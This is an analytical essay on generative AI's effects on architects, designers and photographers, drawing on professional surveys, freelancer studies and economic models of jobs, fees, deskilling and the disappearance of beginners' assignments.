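MBH Architects worked this way with the software company Autodesk and the housing manufacturer Factory OS on Project Phoenix, a development of 316 modular homes on a noisy, congested site in West Oakland, California. In RIBA (2024), an Autodesk executive writes that the technology made the housing faster to design and build. Autodesk sells the software, so this is weak evidence of the time saved. Image generators are also common at this stage. According to InsideHook's *A New Study Reveals AI’s Inroads in Architecture*, Patrik Schumacher of Zaha Hadid Architects said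 in 2023 that the firm used AI on a significant share of its projects. Producing more images does not necessarily lead to better concepts, and the experiment with architecture students found no clear gain in quality.

In Britain, a new building usually has to meet building regulations, which set technical requirements such as those for fire safety, and get planning permission, which depends more on judgement about whether it suits its surroundings. AI is better suited to the technical requirements. By 2026, 40 per cent of AI users in RIBA's survey used it to check standards and regulations. A program can check the width of a staircase against the rules, but it cannot negotiate with a planning officer or persuade the neighbours. Bryan C. Lee Jr., founder of the American firm Colloqate Design, argues in AIA's *The next generation of architects is entering a profession in flux* (2026) that firms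 should involve young staff in this kind of work with communities.

Technical drawings and specifications leave less room for error because a contractor builds from them. Half of the AI users in RIBA's 2025 survey disagreed that AI had made their specifications more accurate, and only 16 per cent agreed. May Winfield of the engineering firm Buro Happold warns in the same report that a chatbot may wrongly confirm that a design is safe and buildable. Somebody also has to catch mismatches like the one in the Remote Labor Index, where an attractive bathroom picture came with a malformed 3D model. DataForm Lab, whose founder advises RIBA on AI, is developing more specialised software that turns a finished digital model into instructions for a factory. This could remove some drawing work altogether.

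AI is mostly still being tested on building sites. RICS's *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026), from the surveyors' professional body, found that about two-thirds of 1,883 construction respondents worldwide worked in organisations that used AI somewhere, usually in early pilots. That use could be in the office rather than on site. When a builder opens an old wall and finds a pipe that isn't on the drawings, someone has to inspect it, agree a change with the contractor and tell the client what it will cost.

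In a separate survey about the profession in 2035, RIBA (2025) found that 10 per cent of architects thought AI and automation would leave the early stages of briefing, concept design and spatial coordination unaffected.

### How far the law protects architects

Clients who generate their own drawings cannot hold the software responsible if the building fails. Croft and Benz stress that architects remain accountable for their professional work whatever technology produced it. Architects in RIBA's 2026 research were also unsure whether their insurance would cover errors made by AI. This accountability and the uncertainty about insurance both give firms a reason to have a qualified person check what the software produces.

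This protects the role of the architect who signs the drawings, but not the jobs of the assistants who produce them. Suppose a licensed architect checks the drawings of three assistants, and new software lets one assistant produce them all. The architect is still responsible for the building, but the other two assistants are no longer needed. If software also makes checking quicker, one architect could take responsibility for more buildings, and some licensed architects would lose work too.

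In the UK only registered people may call themselves architects, but the law does not generally reserve the work of designing buildings for them, so a homeowner can hire an unregistered designer who uses AI. In 2026, 55 per cent of respondents to RIBA's survey believed AI would let people without sufficient qualifications design buildings.

The risk to architects probably depends on the type of building. In 2025, 47 per cent of respondents thought AI let people without enough professional knowledge design buildings, but only 23 per cent thought it let people without experience of a sector design specialised ones. Architects could lose house extensions more easily than hospitals, so small practices, which often do domestic work, would lose work first.

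In its "Repeal, Reserve, Regulate" campaign, RIBA argues that the law should go further and require people who make critical decisions about buildings to prove they have the right skills. There is a good safety argument for this, though the rule would also protect RIBA's members from competition. But the British architect Piers Taylor argues in *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does* (2026) that architects have confused making drawings and images with "architectural intelligence", and that retreating into special status only exposes how little control they have over building. If Taylor is right, legal protection could preserve a profession that clients increasingly see as a formality.

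Building codes create work for architects that an untrained client would struggle to do, but because codes are written rules, software is well suited to checking designs against them. As checking tools improve, codes will protect the jobs of people responsible for the result more than the jobs of people who look up the rules.

Site conditions and coordination are harder to automate because the necessary information is often missing or disputed. A shared digital model can reveal that a ventilation duct and a steel beam need the same space, but someone has to get the engineers and the client to agree on a solution. Moving the duct may lower a ceiling, and moving the beam may require the structural engineer to do new calculations. But site work is only part of the job, and firms that invoice by stage usually earn most of their fee before construction begins.

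### Why assistants and renderers are more exposed

Assistants and drafters do much of the work that the tools do best, and no law requires a firm to employ them. *Byggkrisen tog arkitekternas jobb* (2026), an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid, describes visualisations, simple drawings, presentations and alternative floor plans as the traditional way into the profession. It argues that an experienced architect with AI can now do more of this work alone, much as CAD let architects do their own drafting. In RIBA's 2026 survey, 61 per cent of respondents expected AI to make it harder for people early in their careers to gain the skills they need.

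Assistants are also in a weak bargaining position. Peacock (2026), in *Many London architecture firms not paying London Living Wage*, reports that most London studios in an annual salary survey paid "Part I" assistants less than the voluntary wage meant to cover the city's living costs. These assistants have a first degree but are years from qualifying. Their low pay reduces what a firm can save by replacing them, but a firm that must pay for software anyway may still prefer to leave a vacancy unfilled.

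Renderers, who make realistic pictures of unbuilt designs, often work for outside companies. When an architect generates those pictures instead, the practice records higher productivity and no redundancies. A survey of architects would not show the renderer's lost commission.

### Expected and observed job losses

The surveys contain many more predictions of job losses than reports of them.

| Survey | Already happened | Expected |
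|---|---|---|
| RIBA, 2024 | 7% of AI users said AI had led to staff reductions | 36% expected reductions within two years |
| RIBA, 2025 | 3% of respondents said the same | 18% expected reductions within two years |
| RIBA, 2026 | "No clear evidence" of cuts across the sector | 59% expected reductions across the profession |
| American Institute of Architects, May 2026 | 3% of firms had cut staff because of AI; 2% had added staff | – |

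In each of RIBA's first two surveys, about 3 per cent of all respondents, or roughly 15 people, reported staff reductions. The apparent fall from 7 to 3 per cent arises because the first figure covers only the 41 per cent who used AI, and 7 per cent of that group is about 3 per cent of all respondents.

Expectations of job losses did not necessarily triple between 2025 and 2026 either, because the two questions differed. The 2025 question came alongside others about the respondent's own practice, and RIBA interpreted the answers as predictions about jobs there. The 2026 question was about the whole profession. An architect can easily expect AI to reduce jobs in general but not at their own firm. Another 2025 question offers a closer comparison, with 49 per cent expecting AI to have a negative effect on employment opportunities for architects. Pessimism has probably grown, but by much less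 than threefold.

In the United States, 88 per cent of firm leaders said AI had had no effect on staffing over the past year, according to the American Institute of Architects' monthly report *ABI May 2026* (2026). Another 7 per cent gave answers that fitted none of the categories. These figures count firms rather than jobs, and large firms were more likely than others to have hired because of AI, so the total number of jobs could have risen or fallen. A leader who decided not to replace a departing assistant might also have reported no effect.

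The same survey found more firms short of architectural staff than overstaffed. The 23 per cent that were understaffed needed an average of four more people, while the 15 per cent that were overstaffed had five too many. For every 100 firms, that makes

(23 × 4) − (15 × 5) = 17

more positions to fill than surplus staff. Nearly two-thirds of leaders also said that recruiting was a problem. This is hard to square with large-scale displacement, but it does not reveal whether firms wanted graduates or people with ten years' experience.

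Graduates describe a much tougher market. Erin Pellegrino, an architect and professor, told the AIA that young architects feel there are "too many of us" for the available jobs. The AIA also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found architecture graduates had among the highest unemployment rates of any college major. In the 2022–23 school year, 84 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree found work in the field within a year, but the accrediting board has not published newer figures that would show whether hiring has worsened since.

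The building slump could explain much of this. By mid-2026 US architecture billings had been falling for 41 months, according to Architectural Record's *Architecture Billings Index Remains Stuck in Summertime Slump* (2026). Yet architectural services employed 204,600 people that January, nearly 2,000 more than a year earlier, according to AIA's *ABI February 2026* (2026). Billings per employee therefore probably fell, whereas a large AI effect should have raised them. Firms may be keeping experienced people because they would be hard to replace. The employment total covers all staff, so it could also hide a shift from junior to senior employees.

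Sweden has had a deeper slump, with housebuilding down by more than half. Realtid reports that Swedish architecture firms' revenue fell by 4 per cent in 2025 and their staff by 3 per cent, while their profit margin rose from 4 to 5.2 per cent. Realtid rightly cautions that higher profits with fewer people do not prove that AI is responsible. Revenue per employee fell by about 1 per cent (0.96 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.99). The margin improved because total costs fell by about 5 per cent, more than either revenue or staff. Firms may have cut rent or outside contractors, for example. AI could still have made architects more productive if fees were falling at the same time, but these figures cannot separate the effects of productivity and fees.

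Realtid's main concern is that firms will not rehire when building recovers. Britain may provide an early test, because practices there reported workloads in February 2026 that were 6 per cent higher than a year earlier, the first annual rise since summer 2022, according to Specification Online's *Workload outlook improves as practices report growing workloads, says RIBA* (2026).

### Fees

Architects are even more pessimistic about fees than about jobs. In 2025 half of RIBA's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on fees, and only 16 per cent expected a positive one. The survey results on quality help to explain why. A practice can justify charging more for a better building, but if it can only offer the same building sooner, the client has a reason to ask for a discount.

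There is little sign yet that AI has caused fees to fall. In HPAC's *AIA: Design Billings Remained Soft in January*, 56 per cent of US firm leaders said that negotiating design fees was harder than two years before, but the shortage of projects at many firms could explain this without AI. Project complexity was another source of discontent in Britain, where 69 per cent of RIBA's respondents in 2025 thought it had already made current fees unsustainable.

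## Deskilling, entry-level work and the claim that value moves to concepts

Designers and photographers often hear that AI will take over production and leave them with better-paid conceptual work. The strongest version of this claim is that clients will pay more for judgement, direction and taste as production gets cheaper. A restaurant owner who can generate fifty menu designs in an afternoon still has to pick one, and a bad choice does as much damage as before. Cheaper production also lets clients start more projects, each of which needs a direction. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that when a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the workers who remain are paid more. And if AI designs tend to look alike, a company that wants to stand out has another reason to hire someone with taste.

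The claim that value moves to concepts faces three main objections. AI also produces concepts, so it competes with conceptual work. Studios need fewer directors than production staff, so most production workers could not move up even if directing paid better. And people learn judgement by doing production work, so a profession that automates production may run out of people who have it.

The claim that value moves to concepts is popular, which can make it sound better established than it is. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), a review of online media, found that the dominant story presents creativity as freed from the labour of making things. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal Work and Occupations, is more sceptical. It presents evidence on how creative work is valued, on inequality and on AI adoption, and describes AI as challenging the old view that human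 judgement protects such work from automation.

The Savannah College of Art and Design surveyed more than 100 creative leaders and concluded that the main challenge in creative practice is now direction. But 63 per cent of them judged the success of AI mainly by time saved, and only 16 per cent by output quality, customer outcomes or revenue growth, according to Savannah CEO's *SCAD's New AI Insights Report Accelerates Creative Value* (2026). Companies may value good judgement without crediting AI for it, but these answers give little sign that employers are paying more for better decisions.

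### Adobe's evidence on tasks and hiring

The most detailed case for the hopeful view is Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), the June study behind the reported 8 per cent rise in creative job postings. It draws on job postings, interviews, and surveys of 1,433 working creatives in the US and UK and 3,300 people training for creative work in eleven countries. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing the people who do it.

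The table shows how many US respondents used generative AI substantially for particular tasks. The last row counts any use by creative professionals in all fields.

| Task | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Photographers: removing distracting background elements | 57.6% |
| Photographers: combining several images | 50.0% |
| Photographers: retouching colour and tone | 45.1% |
| Photographers: setting up camera and lighting | 8.1% |
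| All creative professionals: reviews with collaborators | 24.1% |

Photographers used AI much more for finishing pictures than for setting up a shoot. Adobe argues that AI has made the beginning and end of a project faster, and that the work in between, such as choosing among options and negotiating with clients, has expanded. Adobe acknowledges that it did not measure how people spent their time, so the claim of expansion rests mostly on interviews. Even if designers spend more hours choosing and directing, clients may not pay more for those hours.

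Hiring requirements changed modestly. The share of creative job postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10 per cent in September 2025 to 15 per cent in April 2026, when it was 18 per cent among medium-sized and large employers and 8 per cent among the smallest. Adobe found that employers were adding AI skills to postings for existing jobs, such as graphic designer and video editor, rather than hiring for a new occupation.

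The 8 per cent rise in postings is very weak evidence of growth, because Adobe changed its data source between the two dates. It took the September postings from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe took the April postings from the data company Revelio Labs. The total was about 10,500 in September and 11,300 in April, and the difference could easily come from how each source collects and classifies postings. The change of source could also have affected the share of postings that listed AI skills.

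Adobe benefits if designers believe that learning its AI tools will protect their careers. Its other publications have a similar message. *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten creatives said generative AI had improved their work. The June study is more credible because it includes results that don't help sales. About 46 per cent of US creative professionals thought AI was likely to threaten their profession, and some respondents had lost social media work because clients now made the posts themselves. Like most such surveys, it reached people who were still working.

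### AI also produces concepts

The division between cheap production and valuable concepts does not match how people use AI. In Adobe's survey, 82 per cent of US creative professionals said AI was well able to help with brainstorming. Ideation was also one of the biggest sources of efficiency in the Savannah college's survey, at 63 per cent, just behind content creation at 67 per cent. Photographers hardly use AI for setting up lights, although that is production work. Whether a task happens on a screen seems to predict AI use better than whether it is conceptual.

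Some clients' rules even protect production work more than concept work. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI to storyboard and mock up ideas, but not to generate people for final advertisements. A photographer still has to take the final picture under that rule, but an illustrator who used to draw the storyboards may lose work.

Clients also generate concepts before they hire anyone. In PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients*, photographers describe clients who arrive with AI-made mock-ups that look like finished photographs. When clients brought rough sketches, photographers decided much of the picture themselves. A client with a detailed mock-up has already done part of the conceptual work and is paying the photographer mainly to reproduce the image.

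AI mock-ups also create some new work, because they may show scenes that are impractical or far over budget. The photographers' agency Webber now requires clients to get its approval for these mock-ups, so that it can check whether the photographer can deliver them. Checking them takes experience, but PetaPixel doesn't report that anyone pays extra for it.

Designers can respond by looking for ideas that AI would not produce. One creative director told Adobe that after brainstorming, the team gives its brief to an AI and starts again if the AI suggests any of the same ideas. This could lead to more original campaigns. But the agency also discards ideas it could once have sold, so it spends more time on each campaign and earns less per hour unless it raises its price.

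But conceptual work involves more than having ideas. It also includes understanding what the client needs, choosing a direction and defending it when the sales department disagrees. There is much less evidence that AI has taken over these tasks, and the low use of AI in reviews with collaborators suggests that people still do most of them. The objection therefore undermines the claim that ideas as such will become more valuable, but it does less to weaken the claim that responsibility for decisions will keep its value.

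### How many directors the market needs

Suppose a studio has one art director and four production designers, and software lets one designer do the work of four. The same projects would then need two people instead of five. To keep all five, the studio would have to sell two and a half times as many projects. That would create work for two and a half directors and two and a half production designers, so even with that much growth, only one or two of the four production designers would become directors.

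Interviews suggest that a change of this size is possible in some firms, though the evidence is second-hand. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) quotes a Bangladeshi web developer who said that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. He was not a graphic designer himself, and neither he nor Hasan measured the difference.

Competition for directing jobs may also increase. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model how AI can lower the expertise needed to enter an occupation. This pushes pay down because more people can do the work, but higher productivity pushes it up. The net effect differs between occupations. Newcomers could enter conceptual work in this way if they can use AI to produce convincing proposals.

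Adobe estimates that 12 million American adults are training to become creative professionals, about three times the number of existing professionals and students in creative subjects combined. Most are changing careers, and 77 per cent consider AI very important to their plans. Adobe projected the total from the share of people who passed a survey's screening questions, so it probably includes many who will never apply for a design job. Even if only one in ten succeeded, 1.2 million more people would be looking for creative work.

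The count of directors and production staff leaves out designers who do both kinds of work. A freelance designer who spends less time on layouts can offer a client more advice without waiting for a director's job to open. How much that helps depends on whether the client will pay for the advice.

### When skill loses its price

Deskilling can happen without workers losing any skill, if the market stops paying for what they know. Hasan's interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 show how this can happen in a negotiation. Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their work, including 10 of the 11 in design and media. Sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 of those used it themselves.

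Eleven of the 16 freelancers thought that AI was replacing other people or other kinds of work. Some said it threatened beginners or people who didn't update their skills, and others said it threatened simple tasks such as banners. They saw learning to use AI as a way to stay safe. Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind", because each freelancer has a reason to adopt the tools, but the price of the work falls when competitors and clients have them too.

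One woman who did marketing and design work said clients offered her less and told her it was because they could do the work with AI. A freelancer who needs the job may accept the lower offer even if the AI would have failed, so tests of what AI can do will miss some of its effect on pay.

A former graphic designer said that freelancers in his community had once refused to make a logo for less than $5, but that some now charged $1 to $3. At $2, a designer has to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn as much as at $5. AI may save enough time to make the extra logos, but it does not supply customers for them. The former designer blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template services such as Canva and AI, so generative AI does not account for the whole fall in price.

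Hasan's study is better evidence of how prices can fall than of how often they do. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered prices. Most participants were young students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and he did the final coding of their answers alone.

A much larger study also suggests that skill is losing market value, though it is hard to apply to images. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used freelancers' profiles and hourly rates to predict how many contracts each person would get, then calculated how much of the prediction came from price and how much from signs of skill, such as education, work history and client reviews.

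The table compares the types of work most exposed to language models, such as translation, with unexposed work. The figures show how the gap between them changed after ChatGPT's release.

| Change in the most exposed work | Whole period after release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill signals to predicted demand | −7.8% | −10.1% |
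| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Part of the fall in the contribution of skill signals is automatic. The contributions add up to predicted demand, so when contracts fell by 7 per cent, the contributions had to fall by about as much in total. If clients order fewer translations, a profile that describes a translator will predict fewer contracts, even if the remaining clients care about skill as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the contribution of price, which rose while the total fell.

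Their other two tests are more convincing. Freelancers with strong records lost more of their advantage in exposed work than elsewhere, and clients in exposed work shifted more towards cheaper freelancers. This fits the earlier finding that a good record did not protect designers on Upwork. It also makes sense if AI helps weaker workers most, as the Figma trial suggested, because a client who expects similar results from two freelancers has little reason to choose the more expensive one.

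The study shows very little about photographers because, like the earlier research on artists' earnings, it measures exposure to language models only, and photography scores just 0.02 out of 1. The profiles date from March 2026, so the study omits anyone who had closed an account by then. The evidence that pay for skill is falling is therefore fairly good for online freelance work in general, but more tentative for design.

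### Whether the middle of the market is emptying

In a more pessimistic version of the argument, cheap AI work and expensive human work survive while everything in between disappears. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a model with this result. In it, AI is very cheap but cannot exceed a certain quality, while people can exceed it at a much higher cost.

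The main idea follows from how clients choose in the model. A client values a design at θ × q, where q is its quality and θ is what the client would pay for one more unit of quality. With a price p, the client's gain is θq − p, minus the trouble of searching through a market full of AI content, which is the same for every purchase. The client will therefore choose a person (H) over AI (A) only if

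p_H ≤ p_A + θ(q_H − q_A)

which means that the designer can charge the price of the AI design plus the value of the extra quality. In the table, with invented numbers, θ is $10 and an AI design costs $20. The first column of prices ignores search costs.

| Quality of the designer's work | Most the client would pay without AI | With AI at quality 65 | With AI at quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $700 | $70 | nothing |
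| 80 | $800 | $170 | nothing |
| 100 | $1,000 | $370 | $120 |

In Zhang and Zhang's model, designers who are only slightly better than AI leave the market, because they have to do the whole job but can charge only for a small improvement. The best designer stays but has to charge less than before. In their calculation, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 and the share of consumers who buy it falls from 14.4 to 12.8 per cent, which implies a 23 per cent fall in revenue. The model is therefore a poor basis for the claim that clients will pay more for the best human work. That claim depends on something the model leaves out, such as designers using AI to improve their own work.

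Zhang and Zhang also simulate a market with 50 human creators, of whom about 18 per cent remain at the end. The survivors have moved from technical towards creative skill. This result largely follows from an assumption that AI's technical ability improves about five times as fast as its creative ability. The 18 per cent is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang search for settings in which some people would survive.

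The market data do not show an empty middle. Simple logo contests declined and weaker sellers left the stock site, which suggests losses at the bottom, but the Upwork studies suggest that experienced freelancers lost work too. On Pixiv, the most prolific illustrators cut their uploads while the less prolific half posted more. None of these studies measured the quality of paid work across the whole market. To test the model, researchers would need independent ratings of designs that clients bought before and after the tools arrived, to see whether a gap in quality appeared just above the level AI can reach.

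That level is also rising. Zhang and Zhang set AI's creative quality at 65 per cent of the human level, based on their view of the tools in late 2025. In blind votes on single designs, the best AI systems now do about as well as human designers or better, though they still fail most complete commissions. AI may therefore already threaten designers near the top of the market for social media graphics, but only those much lower down for full sets of packaging files.

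### Whether working designers lose skill

Designers could also lose skills they stop using. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that this is happening to freelancers. Clients generate a first draft with AI, notice its faults and hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The freelancer then spends time removing errors instead of practising the craft. Freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, so they have few other chances to practise. Better AI may eventually take over the corrections as well.

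Some of Hasan's interviews fit the first part of this argument. A graphic designer said that many clients now sent her AI-generated ideas as the brief, which she had to redo in her own way. But she was redoing the ideas rather than just checking them, so she may still have been using most of her usual skills. The source of the idea had changed, and possibly also what the client was willing to pay.

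Rajpal's position paper takes its main cases from translation and software. It draws on interviews with freelancers from a study still in progress and does not test anyone's skill. Its argument is also in tension with Rajpal's point that finding errors in fluent machine output can take more care than doing the work from scratch. If so, correction work should keep some skills in use, such as noticing faults, even if others decline, such as composing a page. The argument gives stronger reasons to expect lower pay than to expect less capable designers.

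Motivation might matter too. In an experiment described in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, participants put less effort into a creative task when they were told that AI had written a set of slogans. People who make less effort may learn less, but the task was short and the participants did not use AI themselves.

Some people report the opposite. One creative director told Adobe that AI had made him draw more, because he wanted to get away from it. In a British survey by Queen Mary University of London, learning opportunities were among the aspects of creative work that AI had improved most, although far more people reported declines in pay and job security than improvements in learning opportunities. To measure lost skill directly, researchers would have to give designers the same task without AI at the start and end of a year, and compare heavy users of AI with those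 who rarely used it. Without a test like that, the evidence that working designers are losing skill is weak.

### The assignments on which beginners trained

Beginners may never learn the skill. A plain commercial job gives the client an adequate picture and gives a new photographer paid practice. Photographing forty handbags on a white background teaches someone how leather reflects light and how to keep a client calm when the samples arrive late. If the client generates the pictures, the beginner loses both the fee and the practice.

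Some photographers worry about how newcomers will get started without these jobs, according to a Vogue article that PetaPixel summarises. One blamed "the whittling away of boring, forgettable 'functional' photography" for endangering the whole industry. Jack Davison, a successful commercial photographer who asked his Instagram followers about AI, said he could afford to turn down jobs that required it. Photographers still building a client list usually can't, and one of his followers had lost two good clients by refusing.

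Fashion brands' online shops are one place where these jobs are disappearing. In *AI stole my styling job*, Price (2026), a writer who had styled shoots for years to earn extra money, describes brands replacing routine website shoots with generated images. When a brand cancels a shoot, a photographer's assistant, a make-up artist and a model can also lose a day's work, and some of them may be beginners.

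This decline began before generative AI. The Fstoppers opinion piece *How Photographers Made Themselves Replaceable* points out that 3D models had already replaced much product photography. A client with a realistic 3D model of a toaster can show it from any angle without booking a studio. Some beginners would therefore have lost these assignments even without image generators. The generators extend the loss to photographs of clothes and people, which were harder to model.

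Accounts from design and software describe effects on junior jobs as well as small commissions. The web developer Hasan interviewed said AI had replaced all the junior positions he knew of. Most architects in RIBA's 2026 survey expected AI to make it harder to gain early-career skills. Columbia SIPA (2026) cites a US study that found lower employment in occupations more exposed to AI, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. The study covered the whole economy, not design specifically.

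Beginners might learn judgement in other ways. An architecture student can ask software for ten floor plans and discuss with a teacher which would be unpleasant to live in and why. The profession survived the move from drawing boards to computers, but architects who learned to draw on a computer still had to decide where each wall went. A student who generates a whole plan can skip those decisions. AI may also let beginners take on more ambitious projects sooner, as many of the career changers in Adobe's survey presumably hope.

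If clients no longer pay for this learning, someone else has to. British creative businesses are among the least likely to have training plans, according to CREAATIF, a research project on AI and creative work. It also reports that 28 per cent of freelancers could not stay in the sector without a partner's income. Unpaid practice would therefore favour people with savings or family support, and the profession could lose talented beginners who have neither.

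Accounts from several countries and professions describe the same kinds of beginners' work disappearing, which makes the loss fairly credible. There is little direct evidence for the further claim that today's beginners will become less skilled professionals, because nobody has yet followed a group of them for long enough. Hasan suggests a simpler measure that platforms could produce now, the share of jobs won by new accounts. If that share fell while the total number of jobs held steady, it would be a sign that beginners were finding it harder to get work.

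Access to training already differs among graduates. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project surveyed more than 2,000 US arts and design graduates in 2025, and 52 per cent used AI professionally, according to Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*. A documentary about the survey suggests that people were more likely to adopt AI if they could bear the risk. In Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*, the project's researchers ask "who has the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful". One creative director in the film works at an advertising agency that employs a specialist to keep up with the tools and teach them to staff, whereas a freelancer has to learn them between jobs.
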